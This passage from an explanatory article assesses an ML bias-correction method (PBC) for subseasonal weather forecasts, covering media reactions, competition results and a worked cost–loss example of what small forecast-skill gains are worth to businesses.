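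Other coverage was more tentative. Marshall Shepherd wrote in Forbes on 23 October that PBC could extend predictability beyond two weeks, according to MIT News' *A First Look At The U.S. Midterm Election Day Weather Forecast*. CBS Boston meteorologist Jacob Wycoff visited Cohen for a report on how the tool may break through the "predictability desert", according to MIT News' *An accurate 6-week weather forecast?*.

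MIT's news office chose and summarised these items, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters in general think. They are also reactions to a publication rather than attempts to check it. The competition's organisers had more evidence. Their conference abstract, *Insights from the AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026), reported that machine-learning corrections of dynamical forecasts achieved the highest skill in the first season, and that both dynamical and machine-learning forecasting needed further development. This supports PBC's general approach, although Talib is a co-author of the PBC paper.

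### What a small amount of skill is worth

A forecast only slightly better than climatology can still save money for someone who uses it often. The amount saved depends on what the user can do about the weather, as a simple cost–loss calculation shows.

Suppose a business loses $100 whenever a week in the warmest fifth catches it unprepared, but can avoid the loss by buying protection in advance. Protection is worth buying when it costs less than the expected loss, which is $100 times the chance of such a week. With climatology alone, that chance is always 20%, so the business buys protection every week if it costs less than $20 and never buys it if it costs more.

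In this example, it receives well-calibrated forecasts that lean towards warmth in half of all weeks and equally towards cold in the other half. The table shows the average weekly saving compared with using climatology, before and after a doubling of skill like the one for AIFS-SUBS.

| Cost of protection | Weekly expense with climatology | Saving at RPSS 0.03 | Saving at RPSS 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
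| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 35 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

For example, if protection costs 25 and the RPSS is 0.06, the business buys protection in warm-leaning weeks, when the risk is about 29%, but not in the other weeks, when the risk is about 11%. Its average expense is (25 + 11.4)/2 = 18.2, which is 1.8 less than with climatology.

Doubling the skill more than triples the saving when protection costs 15 or 25, but increases it by only 41% when protection costs 20. It adds no saving when protection costs 10 or 35, because the forecasts never move far enough from 20% to change the decision. The claim of "twice the skill" is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular user would benefit.

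Real forecasts depart further from climatology in some weeks than in others, and this can help users whose protection is expensive. Suppose a forecaster issues climatology in nine weeks out of ten, and in the tenth gives the five categories probabilities of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40%, in that order or reversed. The RPSS is again about 0.03. A business whose protection costs 35 now saves 0.25 a week on average, because it pays for protection only when the risk is 40%.

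All of these savings require accurate probabilities. If a forecaster says 40% when the true chance is 30%, the same business pays 35 to avoid an average loss of 30. Bias correction can be valuable for this reason alone, especially to users who would otherwise rely on raw forecasts.

The savings also become reliable only over many decisions. With a cost of 25 and an RPSS of 0.06, the weekly saving averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 32. A business with one site would do worse with the forecasts than without them in about one year out of three, compared with 3 or 4% of years for a company with 20 sites in unrelated climates. Nearby sites often have the same weather, so most real companies would fall in between.

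This makes the value of PBC hardest to establish for rare disasters. Guan and colleagues do not estimate its economic value. They mention the 2018 floods in Kenya. Seasonal forecasts failed to predict those floods, but subseasonal rainfall forecasts gave clear warning in time to prepare. PBC did not produce those forecasts, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence often consists of isolated case studies.

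Winn's main example is the Texas power failure of February 2021, in which at least 246 people died. He suggests that with more warning, officials could have brought in extra natural gas by truck. The nine-year test includes the week beginning 15 February 2021, so Guan and colleagues could check what PBC would have forecast for Texas three and four weeks ahead, but the preprint does not include that forecast.
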